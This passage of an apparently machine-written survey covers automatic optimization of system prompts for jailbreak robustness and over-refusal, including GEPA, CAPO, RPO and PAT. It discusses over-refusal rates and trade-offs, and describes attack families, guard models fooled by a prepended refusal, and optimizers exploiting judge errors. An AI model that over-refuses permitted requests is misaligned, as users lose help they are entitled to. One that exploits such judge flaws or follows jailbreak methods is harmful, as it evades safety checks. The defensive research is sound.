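# Automatic optimization of system prompts for safety and jailbreak robustness

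## System prompts, jailbreaks and automatic prompt optimizers

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation with a language model and that the user normally cannot edit. It may set the model's task, tone and answer format, or the kinds of request it must refuse. A prompt optimizer is a program that proposes changes to a prompt, scores each version on examples and keeps the best. Developers can use one to make a model's answers to mathematics problems more accurate, or to find wording that makes the model refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Since 2023, researchers have tried optimizing both whole system prompts and short defensive texts placed around the user's message for safety. This approach is appealing partly because it requires no retraining and works on models whose weights the developer cannot change.

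### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives the separate messages in a chat window as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running language models, explains that a template converts the messages into this sequence, often adding control tokens that mark where the system message, the user's message and the model's answer begin. The last marker usually opens the model's turn, and the model continues the sequence from there. If the developer leaves that marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

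Developers choose how to mark the roles. For example, the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training data that contained an instruction and a separate input. The developers assigned the instruction to the user and treated the input as context, although they could have made the instruction a system prompt.

Defensive text goes into the same sequence, either inside the system prompt or as a prefix or suffix to the user's message. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection, ran two such defenses by changing only the input text, with the same model and decoding settings as in the undefended condition.

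An instruction can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from its weights and everything earlier in the sequence. The weights are fixed by training, but a developer can still change the probabilities by adding an instruction to the sequence.

Nothing in this machinery forces the model to prioritize the system prompt, though. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that models learn this precedence in training, so it can fail by accident or under manipulation. They took the system prompt of a real adventure game, added between one and twenty simple if-then rules, and sent messages that triggered the rules. The messages contained no attacks or conflicting instructions. All five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, followed a few rules reasonably well, but their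 pass rates fell toward zero as the number of rules grew. Those models are old now, but the result is a warning to anyone hoping to harden a prompt by adding many rules.

Training can strengthen the precedence. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between roles, ranked from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and tool. (OpenAI splits what others call the system prompt into a system message from the model's provider and a developer message from the application's developer.) The rule starts with all possible responses and goes through the roles in that order, keeping only the responses that also satisfy each role's instructions. If no response would remain, that role's instructions are ignored. For example, when the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the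 user's request is ignored.

With a safety policy in the system prompt, the original model behaved unsafely in 6.6% of cases and the retrained one in 0.7%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that merely stating the order of priority in the prompt brought little benefit on an earlier benchmark, IHEval. A safety prompt that works well on one model may therefore be weak on another, and an optimizer that changes only the prompt cannot make up for missing training.

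### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user input built to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or tool output, to divert it from its user's task, so the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. The term is used loosely, and Guo and colleagues also use "direct injection" for cases where the conflicting instruction comes from the user.

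*IH-Benchmark* (2026) classes jailbreaks, injections and the extraction of secret system prompts as failures of the instruction hierarchy when they produce behavior that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. This framing is useful for seeing what a system prompt can contribute, but it fits less well when there is no system prompt, because a jailbreak then gets around only the model's training, not a written instruction.

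Tests of defenses draw on a few families of attack:

- Hand-written attacks ask the model to play a role, claim special privileges or wrap the harmful request in a harmless format.
- Gradient-searched attacks are strings, often unreadable, that an algorithm finds by using a model's gradients to make a harmful answer more likely.
- Model-written attacks come from a second language model, which may draft a prompt, see how the target responds and revise.
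- Perturbation attacks disguise the wording of the request, for instance by encoding it.

Gradient search requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs. Closed weights give limited protection, because attack strings found on an open model sometimes work on a closed one. Among defenses, Robust Prompt Optimization uses gradients to find a defensive suffix, so it needs white-box access to some model during the search. An optimizer that rewrites a prompt in ordinary words can work from the model's outputs alone.

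The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer.

### Safety prompts written by hand

The first defensive prompts were a few sentences of plain English. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-Reminder, which puts text before and after the user's message. The text before it tells ChatGPT to be responsible, avoid harmful or misleading content and answer the following query responsibly, and the text after it repeats the reminder. Xie and colleagues built 580 test cases by combining 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful instructions. On the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, Self-Reminder reduced the ASR from 67.21% to 19.34%. The starting figure is somewhat inflated because they had kept only prompts that already worked on undefended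 ChatGPT more than 20% of the time.

Results on other models varied. GPT-4 fell from 20.00% to 4.65% and Llama-2 from 14.17% to 4.97%, but Vicuna, an open model trained without an emphasis on values, fell only from 86.69% to 69.62%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder helps only if training has already given the model values to be reminded of, which fits the later work on instruction hierarchies. They found few side effects on ordinary language tasks, though accuracy on one task with a "neutral" option fell from 72.90% to 69.03%, perhaps because the reminder made ChatGPT more cautious.

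Goal Prioritization responds to the complaint that Self-Reminder stresses safety without telling the model what to do when safety and helpfulness conflict. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) instruct the model to put safety first. They add two worked examples, a harmless question with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal, and have the model write a short analysis before each reply. On their 1,000 test cases, ChatGPT's ASR fell from 66.4% to 3.6%, compared with 28.1% with Self-Reminder. Goal Prioritization's ASR rose to 10.8% without the worked examples and to 10.5% without the analysis.

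These gains came with worse answers to harmless questions, especially from smaller models. On one set of such questions, Vicuna-7B's win rate against a reference model fell from 72.5% to 50.0%, while ChatGPT's fell from 96.3% to 87.5%. Vicuna-7B also still gave harmful answers to 35.0% of the attacks.

The averages also depend on the mixture of attacks. Of the 50 attack prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, 29 were hand-written, ten came from a program that varied hand-written ones, and only four came from gradient search. Attacks also become less effective over time. On the same test, with no defense, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an ASR of 48.3% and the January 2024 version had 11.9%. The figures for both prompts are best read as historical results, but researchers still use the prompts for comparison. *Beyond the Prompt* includes Self-Reminder among its baselines, and Reš, Kaška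 and colleagues (2026) compare their defense with Goal Prioritization in *AlcaTRAz*.

These experiments don't show whether anyone had found the best wording. Zhang and colleagues tried seven variants of their prompt. The attack success rate averaged 4.5% on ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and 22.5% on Vicuna-13B, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. An optimizer can exploit differences of that size between prompts that mean nearly the same thing.

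### The optimizer's loop

The Self-Reminder paper contains an early example of automatic prompt optimization. Xie and colleagues used their own reminder and five written by ChatGPT as seed prompts, the prompts from which an optimizer starts. They scored the reminders on a separate training set of 370 jailbreak attempts. In each round, the program measured the current reminder's ASR, picked five attacks that had succeeded, and had GPT-4 suggest why the reminder had failed and then write an improved version. It stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if the ASR on the training set fell below 5%. The researchers chose the reminder with the lowest ASR, which also did better than the hand-written original on the test set.

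Other optimizers differ in how they propose changes, but the cycle is the same: propose, score, select, repeat. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the general problem, which with the weights held fixed comes to

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\pi),\,m)\big]\quad\text{using at most } B \text{ runs.}$$

Here $\pi$ is the prompt, $x$ is an input, $\Phi(x;\pi)$ is the system's answer with that prompt, and $m$ is the information used to grade that answer, such as a correct answer or a rubric. The grader $\mu$ returns a number between 0 and 1. The optimizer searches for the prompt with the highest average score on new inputs, but it can only estimate that average from a limited number of runs on the examples it has. The target model is the model that produces the answers.

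### How GEPA and MIPROv2 search

GEPA is a reflective optimizer, meaning that a language model reads failures and rewrites the prompt in natural language. Agrawal and colleagues divide the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and score the seed prompt on the selection set. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The program picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch of feedback examples.
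2. It collects the inputs, the outputs, any written reasoning, the scores and the grader's comments, for instance which item of a rubric an answer failed.
3. A language model receives this record together with the current prompt, works out what went wrong and writes a new version.
4. The program runs the new version on the same batch. If the score has improved, the new version joins the pool and the program scores it on every example in the selection set.

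When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The grader's comments matter because they can show the rewriting model why an answer failed, for example because it refused a harmless question about medicines, whereas a score of zero shows only that it failed.

GEPA also differs from simpler optimizers in how it chooses which prompt to rewrite. Always choosing the prompt with the best average score tends to trap the search, which uses up its budget on small changes to a prompt that no longer improves. GEPA instead finds the highest score any prompt has reached on each selection example and keeps every prompt that matches at least one of these scores. It then drops a prompt if another scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It picks at random from the rest, giving a higher chance to prompts that have the top score on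 more examples. If one prompt stops role-play attacks but refuses too many medical questions, and another answers those questions but lets the attacks through, both can survive, and a later rewrite can start from either.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's selection rule with two alternatives on four tasks, using the open model Qwen3 8B and changing nothing else in the program. The average score rose by 12.44 points with GEPA's rule, by 6.05 when the program always rewrote the current best prompt, and by 5.11 when it kept a fixed number of top prompts.

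MIPROv2 searches jointly for instructions and worked examples to put in the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues describe it as the leading optimizer before GEPA. On GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2 raised the average score over six tasks from 53.03 to 58.67, while GEPA raised it to 65.22.

The six tasks covered mathematics, question answering, fact verification, instruction following and the protection of private data. None tested resistance to jailbreaks, so although the scores are evidence that the search works, they provide no evidence about safety. The search also doesn't always help. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of different candidates lowered Qwen3 8B's score on the held-out instruction-following test from 36.90 to 28.23.

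An attacker can also use the loop. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA found irrelevant additions to the instructions that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%.

### Three questions to keep apart

Optimizing system prompts raises three separate safety questions: whether an optimizer can harden a prompt, whether the hardened prompt survives an attacker who adapts to it, and whether optimizing a prompt for some other goal weakens safety. Readers can easily mistake evidence on one question for evidence on another.

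Reš and colleagues' program learns a rule for inserting punctuation into the user's message and leaves the system prompt unchanged. Across 33 open-weight models and 22 types of attack, the rule had the best combined score for security and usefulness of the four defenses compared in 73.4% of the pairings of model and attack. This result is relevant to hardening, but all the attacks were static, meaning they were prepared in advance and not changed in response to the defense. Reš and colleagues distinguish an attacker who is unaware of the defense, one who knows that some defense exists, and one who knows the exact rule and can search for a way around it. They tested the unaware attacker and claim no robustness against the one who knows the rule. That attacker would use an adaptive attack, and a low ASR on static attacks does not predict how well a defense will resist adaptive ones.

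The third question arises even when nobody is thinking about jailbreaks. A developer who runs an optimizer to answer customers' questions more accurately may use a score that gives no credit for refusals. The optimizer will then accept a rewrite that drops a safety instruction if accuracy goes up. Whether this makes the model less safe has to be measured, because a quality the score omits can survive by luck. In the search by Reš and colleagues, the score instead omitted usefulness on harmless requests, yet the average score on harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35 out of 10.

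## Setting the objective: refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

A developer who wants the optimized prompt to keep the model useful has to include usefulness in the score. Scoring a safety prompt requires at least two measurements: how the model handles harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Before the search begins, the developer also has to decide which attacker the prompt should withstand, which requests to test it on, how to grade the answers and how to combine the grades.

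### Which attacker to assume

Robustness depends on what the attacker knows. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats robustness against an attacker who fully knows the defense as an ideal rather than a practical goal. It assumes a "grey-box" attacker, from whom the developer can hide the model's parameters and the key parts of the defense. This assumption is reasonable for a company that serves a closed model through its own interface, though less so once users extract the system prompt. It is a poor assumption for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and study.

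An ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so it means little unless the developer states that number. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time and each try is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) reports a similar effect for a guardrail, a separate model that reads an input or an answer and returns "block" or "allow". With a system prompt optimized by GEPA, the guardrail missed 33% of the prompt injections in an ordinary test. When the attacker could send up to 100 queries per attack, about 80% of the attacks got through at least once.

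Building new attacks against every candidate prompt takes a lot of compute, so a developer may have to use static attacks during the search and leave adaptive ones for the final test.

### Which requests to collect

Public benchmarks supply most of the harmful requests. For example, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) combined 520 prompts from AdvBench, 440 from SorryBench, 313 from StrongREJECT and 200 from HarmBench, among others, and removed duplicates. Such requests mostly ask for harmful help openly, so a developer who wants a system prompt to resist jailbreaks also has to apply jailbreak techniques to them.

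The harmless requests need to be chosen as carefully as the harmful ones. Mo and colleagues used 100 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real queries to the Bing search engine. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which evolves a readable defensive suffix, used 100 questions from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Everyday questions like these rarely sound dangerous, so an optimizer testing on them would barely penalize a prompt that made the model refuse anything mentioning poison or explosives.

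Borderline requests close this gap. Some only resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Others are dual-use, meaning the same answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. The right label can also depend on who is asking. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026), which optimizes the program code around a model, used requests that are unsafe for a user with a particular profile, paired with matched benign ones.

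The developer also has to keep some requests out of the search and save them for testing. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used 100 unsafe prompts from one dataset and 100 benign prompts from another to search for short openings that change a model's refusals, then tested the openings on a third dataset. Xiong and colleagues instead drew both their training requests and most of their test requests from AdvBench, although they also tried a separate benchmark.

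Scores from small example sets are noisy. Mo and colleagues optimized on 25 harmful prompts, and Mukherjee and Tanjim on 50 examples per task. With 50 examples, a single answer changes the score by two percentage points, so an optimizer that compares dozens of candidate prompts will sometimes keep one that scored well by chance.

### Scoring by the probability of a refusal

The cheapest score asks how likely the model is to produce a refusal written in advance, such as "I am sorry, I cannot fulfill this request." Xiong and colleagues define it as

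$$S_{\text{refuse}}(d)=\log P(s\mid \tilde u\oplus d)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(s_i\mid \tilde u\oplus d,\;s_{1},\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

Here $\tilde u$ is the jailbreak, $d$ is the defensive text, $\oplus$ joins the two, and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the tokens of the refusal. For harmless requests, the same formula gives the probability of a good reference answer.

Computing the score requires the model to process the text only once, without generating an answer or having one graded. The score also changes when a new wording makes refusal slightly more likely but leaves the visible answer the same, so the search can detect small improvements. Gradient methods depend on this sensitivity, and Prompt Adversarial Tuning uses a loss of this kind.

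But the probability of one particular refusal is only a proxy for safety. A model may refuse in other words, which the score doesn't count, or open with the expected apology and then give the harmful help anyway. Xiong and colleagues' best suffix for Mistral-7B was an instruction to begin with "I'm sorry" if the client's query "relates to defective components". The suffix doesn't describe harm, but it satisfied the score by raising the probability of the expected opening words.

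Access is another obstacle. Jawad and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude interface has no setting that returns token probabilities and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. A developer who relies on those services can compute the score only on some other model. (A few methods instead track how a safety prompt shifts refusal inside the model, which requires even deeper access.)

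Matching keywords in the finished answer doesn't require probabilities but has the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues measured ASR by searching answers for listed phrases. Their printed rule counts an answer as jailbroken if it contains one of these phrases, which seems reversed, since the list consists mostly of refusals such as "I can't assist". One version of the list also includes "never" and "is not", so under the rule they presumably meant, a detailed harmful answer would count as a refusal if it contained "never".

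### Scoring the full answer with a judge model

A judge model is a language model that grades answers, for instance as harmful, refused or helpful. It can recognize an unusually worded refusal or detect an answer that apologizes and then gives instructions. The drawback is that the target model must generate a full answer, and the judge must grade it, for every request under every candidate prompt.

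The judge has to assess refusal and harm separately. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* labels the two independently because an answer that doesn't refuse may still give no harmful help. Confusing them can make a safe model look unsafe. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Anthropic's models had low refusal rates on 100 unsafe prompts because they redirected users to sources of support without plainly refusing, which the classifier counted as engaging with the request. An optimizer using those labels would have replaced helpful redirections with blunt refusals.

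A finer scale can help by distinguishing partial help and safe alternatives from a flat refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a judge that rates how strongly a response refuses, from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (refusing even safe neighboring requests, scolding the user or ending the conversation). Partial help and safe alternatives are rated 2.

Judges also make mistakes that an optimizer can exploit. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested seven guard models, which are trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. Adding a refusal sentence to the start of a harmful answer made all seven change some of their verdicts from harmful to unharmful. The training data are a likely reason, since no answer in one dataset, WildGuardMix, was labeled as both a refusal and harmful. If an optimizer used such a judge, the highest-scoring system prompt could be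 one that makes the model open with a refusal and then comply with a harmful request.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) names the general problem "safety hacking," which occurs when a selected output passes the learned safety score but violates the real safety requirement. The paper studies choosing among several answers, but choosing among prompts creates the same risk, because each additional candidate is another chance to find an error in the judge. Attackers can also target the judge.

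A second judge from another model family gives a partial check. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of models labeled whether a fully cooperative answer would provide something usable, such as a procedure or script. Two GPT models agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 prompts, while two models from different companies agreed on 75.9% of 399 selected cases. The sets differ, so the choice of judges doesn't fully explain the gap, but disagreement on about a quarter of the cases is a good reason to have people read a sample.

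### Two prompts on a day's traffic

Even if every response is graded correctly, the grades alone don't determine which prompt is better. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, 500 of them harmful. Prompt A makes the model refuse 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, while prompt B makes it refuse 96% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---:|---:|
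| Harmful requests refused, of 500 | 450 | 480 |
| Harmful requests answered | 50 | 20 |
| Harmless requests refused, of 99,500 | 995 | 3,980 |
| Score on a half-and-half test | 94.5 | 96.0 |
| Share of daily traffic handled correctly | 99.0% | 96.0% |

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, B scores higher, 96.0 to 94.5. In traffic, B refuses 30 more harmful requests but also 2,985 more harmless ones, or about 100 for each additional harmful one.

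The test understates the effect of B's wrongful refusals because it uses equal proportions of harmful and harmless requests, while the service receives 199 harmless requests for every harmful one. The test score therefore gives one harmful request in traffic the weight of 199 harmless ones. B is the better choice only if a harmful answer is at least 99.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which is plausible for help with a biological weapon but much less so for a rude joke.

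Accuracy on real traffic has the opposite fault, since it gives a harmful answer the same weight as a wrongful refusal. A prompt that refused nothing would score 99.5% and beat both A and B. The developer has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, ideally by category of harm, and can't get those weights from the test set.

### Weighted sum, floor and Pareto front

A weighted sum turns the decision into one number. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests refused and $U$ is the share of harmless requests answered, the score is

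$$S=wH+(1-w)U,\qquad 0\le w\le 1.$$

In the invented example, A scores higher than B if $w$ is below one third, and B scores higher if $w$ is above it. The half-and-half test implicitly sets $w$ to one half.

Any optimizer can use such a score. Mukherjee and Tanjim give half the score for refusing unsafe requests and half for complying with benign ones, with half credit for partial responses. A program that refuses everything or answers everything gets 0.5. They then add this safety score to accuracy and subtract a penalty for tokens, so that saving 1,000 tokens counts as much as one percentage point of accuracy.

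The weights are hard to choose in advance. Xiong and colleagues weighted refusal to helpfulness at 1 to 10 on Llama-2 and 10 to 1 on Mistral, which they considered less aligned. Because their scores were log-probabilities, these ratios can't be read as the number of wrongful refusals to accept for each blocked attack. In a weighted sum, a large gain on one objective can also offset an unacceptable loss on the other.

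A developer can rule out that trade by setting a floor for one quality and maximizing the other among the prompts that meet it. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting choice the "best feasible prompt". If the floor is 95% on refusing harmful requests, only B qualifies, whereas a 2% limit on over-refusal leaves only A.

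Their procedure divides a fixed number of test runs into rounds. After each round, it ranks the prompts that seem to meet the minimum by their main score, places the others below them by how close they come to it, and drops the lowest-ranked. On two summarization tasks, it found prompts that were over 80% and 90% as useful as the best prompt that actually met the minimum, while simpler methods reached 20–50%. Those experiments didn't involve safety, but the method needs only scores, so it could be applied to safety as well.

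A prompt can also clear the floor on the test set by chance. Jawad and colleagues address this by requiring a guardrail's true missed-attack rate to stay below a limit $\alpha$ with high probability. Their simpler method works in four steps:

1. GEPA produces 20 candidate prompts from resampled training data.
2. The program counts each prompt's missed attacks on separate data and calculates an upper bound on its true rate, with an allowance for having tested 20 prompts.
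3. It discards every prompt whose upper bound exceeds $\alpha$.
4. From the rest, it picks the one that lets the most harmless requests through. If none remain, it returns nothing.

The bound is strict. With 20 candidates and an overall error allowance of 10%, missing none of 100 attacks only shows that a prompt's true miss rate is below about 5.2%. The simpler method returned no prompt in four of twelve prompt-injection settings. A second method, which feeds the bounds back into the search, found a qualifying prompt in all twelve.

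Stricter limits on missed attacks lead to more harmless inputs being blocked. On a set of injections hidden in other material, the second method's prompts for GPT-4o mini let through 58% of harmless inputs at a limit of 10% missed attacks, and 86% at a limit of 30%. The newer GPT-5.4 mini did better, at 78% and 89%. Optimizing an average without a limit can fail to reduce missed attacks. GEPA's prompt for GPT-5.4 mini let through slightly more harmless inputs than the unoptimized one but missed 40% of attacks instead of 38%. The guarantee holds only while future inputs resemble the test data, and it doesn't cover adaptive attackers.

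When there are several limits, the optimizer can adjust the weights as it goes. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, rank prompts by

$$J(p,\lambda)=Q(p)-\sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(C_i(p)-\tau_i\big),$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the work, $C_i$ is a cost such as the over-refusal rate, $\tau_i$ is its limit and $\lambda_i$ is its current weight. After each round, the program raises the weight of any cost on which the best prompts exceed the limit and lowers the weight of any cost on which they have room to spare. A language model then sees the failures and the new weights and rewrites the prompts.

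CAPO's prompts met every limit in all six tests with customer-service agents, while those from GEPA with fixed equal weights did so in one. The limits concerned tool use, prompt length and calls for human help, so the result supports the search method but provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

Keeping a Pareto front of prompts postpones the choice. A prompt is on the front if no other prompt does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A and B are both on it, because A answers more harmless requests and B refuses more harmful ones. A third prompt that refused 89% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones would drop out, since A beats it on both objectives. GEPA's selection rule compares prompts example by example, whereas this front compares their averages on each objective.

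The Pareto front shows the developer how much a gain on one objective worsens the others, but it needs enough candidates. *MAGE* (2026) compared prompts on accuracy, length and safety. Three candidates per round varied too little for its method to work, but five were enough to make the front informative. Dong and colleagues note that every prompt on a front may still violate the developer's limits. A Pareto-based optimizer called MOPO did not meet all the limits in any of their six agent tests.

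For safety work, the clearest way to state the goal is to limit both the share of harmful requests the model answers and the share of harmless requests it refuses, because a developer can defend these limits in terms of the requests the model gets wrong. A weighted sum of the two error rates and their Pareto front remain useful for finding prompts that meet the limits.

### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

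Over-refusal benchmarks collect harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest has 250 such prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so a tester can check whether a model that refuses fewer safe prompts also refuses fewer unsafe ones. *aiXamine* (2025), a testing service, combines several sets of prompts, including questions such as "how to kill a Python process", and uses a judge model to grade the answers. OR-Bench has a main set of about 80,000 prompts and a hard subset of about 1,000.

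The labels on these prompts are worth checking before a developer treats the prompts as harmless. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists the hard subset of OR-Bench among benchmarks for harmful content and takes its "borderline" prompts from the main set. RefusalBench, from the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), contains 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Answering raises a model's score except in three categories, including self-harm and human trafficking, where refusing raises it. GPT-5 scored 11.34 and Hermes 4 with reasoning scored 57.1. These scores show that Hermes 4 is more permissive, but part of the difference involves requests that are not harmless.

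Older benchmarks are also becoming less useful for distinguishing between models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public sets and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated. A developer who optimizes a prompt for a current model may therefore see almost no over-refusal on these sets and need harder cases from the service's own domain. The same paper sampled four more answers to every refused prompt outside the harmful group, which is sensible because a model may refuse a borderline request once and answer it the next time.

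These rates don't measure how often a model wrongly refuses requests in traffic. If 2% of a service's harmless requests are borderline and the model refuses a fifth of those and no others, its wrongful refusal rate is 20% on the benchmark but 0.4% in traffic.

### Comparing system prompts on both measures

Few studies directly compare optimized system prompts on both safety and over-refusal. Dong and colleagues do so for a chatbot that solves mathematics problems within limits on safety failures, over-refusal, answer length and character counts. In the table, APO is an earlier optimizer that uses written criticism to rewrite prompts, and CAPO (EA) is a variant of CAPO that uses a different method to choose which prompts to rewrite.

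| Prompt | Safety failures (limit 5%) | Over-refusal (limit 12%) | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial | 0.8% | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| APO | 1.6% | 12.5% | 88.3% |
| GEPA | 0.8% | 15.6% | 92.2% |
| MOPO | 1.6% | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| CAPO (EA) | 3.1% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| CAPO | 0% | 7.8% | 89.8% |

Only the two CAPO prompts met all the limits. The plain CAPO prompt also improved on the initial one in both safety and over-refusal, so changing a prompt can improve one without worsening the other. However, accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.2 points with this prompt.

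The differences are small in absolute terms. All the rates are consistent with a sample of 128 prompts, which would mean the initial prompt failed on one harmful request and CAPO on none. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, and the initial prompt already handled nearly all of them. The comparison is therefore better evidence about reducing over-refusal than about resisting jailbreaks.

Mukherjee and Tanjim compared their system with ten others on user-specific safety, with equal credit for refusing and complying. Their system scored 0.781, and the next best, a prompt optimizer called TextGrad, scored 0.747. Their system could also change the code, for instance by adding a checking step, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of a better prompt.

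Goal Prioritization also worsened answers to harmless requests in Xiong and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, where the win rate fell from 81.37 to 34.29.

### Scoring the safety of the answer instead of refusal

All these scores treat refusal as the right response to a harmful request. OpenAI moved away from this in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that a model trained to choose between full compliance and refusal depends too heavily on how the user presents a request. They asked OpenAI's o3 for the electrical details needed to remotely ignite a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. o3 answered fully when the request read like a technical calculation, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

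Safe-completion training grades what the answer contains. Each response receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r=h\cdot s.$$

A severe violation makes $s$ zero, and helpfulness cannot make up for it. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a reasoned refusal with safe alternatives. A model can therefore earn a good reward on a dual-use question by explaining the general principles and leaving out the operational details.

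OpenAI tested the new safety training method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. In a controlled comparison that changed only the safety training, the method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. The helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The method did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

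The remaining failures were also less serious. On prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automatic grades. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained one, and found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but the reviewers' agreement with the automatic grades makes it less likely that the results only reflect a flaw in the grader.

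A prompt optimizer can use the same score without any training. With an equal-weight sum, a bare refusal with $s=1$ and $h=0$ scores 0.5, the same as a fully helpful but dangerous answer with $s=0$ and $h=1$. With the product, both score 0, while a safe answer with some useful guidance, say $h=0.6$, scores 0.6. However, a fully helpful answer with a mild violation, at $s=0.7$, would score 0.7 and still beat the safe one. A developer who can't accept even mild violations in some category also needs a floor on $s$.

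Changing the score doesn't guarantee that a prompt can produce the behavior the score rewards. OpenAI taught its models to write safe completions by changing their weights, and its experiments don't show how far a system prompt could get similar answers from a model trained to refuse.

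## Optimizing defensive tokens by gradient

A small change in a prompt slightly changes the probability of a refusal, and a developer with access to a model's weights can calculate which changes should raise that probability. Two methods from NeurIPS 2024 use this to build short defensive texts, one token at a time. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) introduces Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), which searches for a 20-token suffix. Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), by Mo and colleagues, searches for a 15-token prefix.

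RPO and PAT both adapt Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient search that other researchers built to find attack strings. They use it to find defensive tokens that make a refusal, rather than a harmful answer, more likely.

### RPO's nested objective

Safety-trained models already refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, so a defensive suffix matters mainly for jailbroken ones. But the most effective jailbreak may depend on the suffix, because an attacker can look for wording that works in spite of it. Zhou and colleagues therefore put the attacker inside the objective. With the suffix written out, the objective for one request is

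$$\min_{d}\; -\log P(s\mid \tilde u^{*}\oplus d),\qquad \tilde u^{*}=\arg\min_{\tilde u\in A(u)}\; -\log P(y\mid \tilde u\oplus d).$$

Here $u$ is a harmful request, $A(u)$ is the set of its jailbroken versions, $d$ is the suffix, $y$ is a harmful answer and $s$ is a refusal. The attacker (right-hand part) picks the jailbreak that makes the harmful answer most likely with the current suffix, and the developer (left-hand part) picks the suffix that makes a refusal most likely against that jailbreak.

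The idea comes from adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs crafted to fool its current version. RPO trains only the suffix and keeps the network's weights fixed.

Zhou and colleagues call the objective "minimax", but that isn't quite accurate. In a true minimax problem, the two sides push the same quantity in opposite directions. Here the attacker raises the probability of one text and the developer raises the probability of another, and a jailbreak can make both unlikely, for instance by making the model ramble. The selected jailbreak is the one that best meets the attacker's objective, so it may not be the worst for the developer's.

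### How the search runs

Zhou and colleagues ran RPO for 500 steps on Llama-2-7B, with 25 harmful instructions from AdvBench. The search works as follows.

1. The program attaches the current suffix to each harmful request and builds jailbreaks against the combination. It generates new ones with GCG and with PAIR, which has a second language model write and revise them. A third jailbreak, a hand-written role-play about an amoral chatbot, stays fixed.
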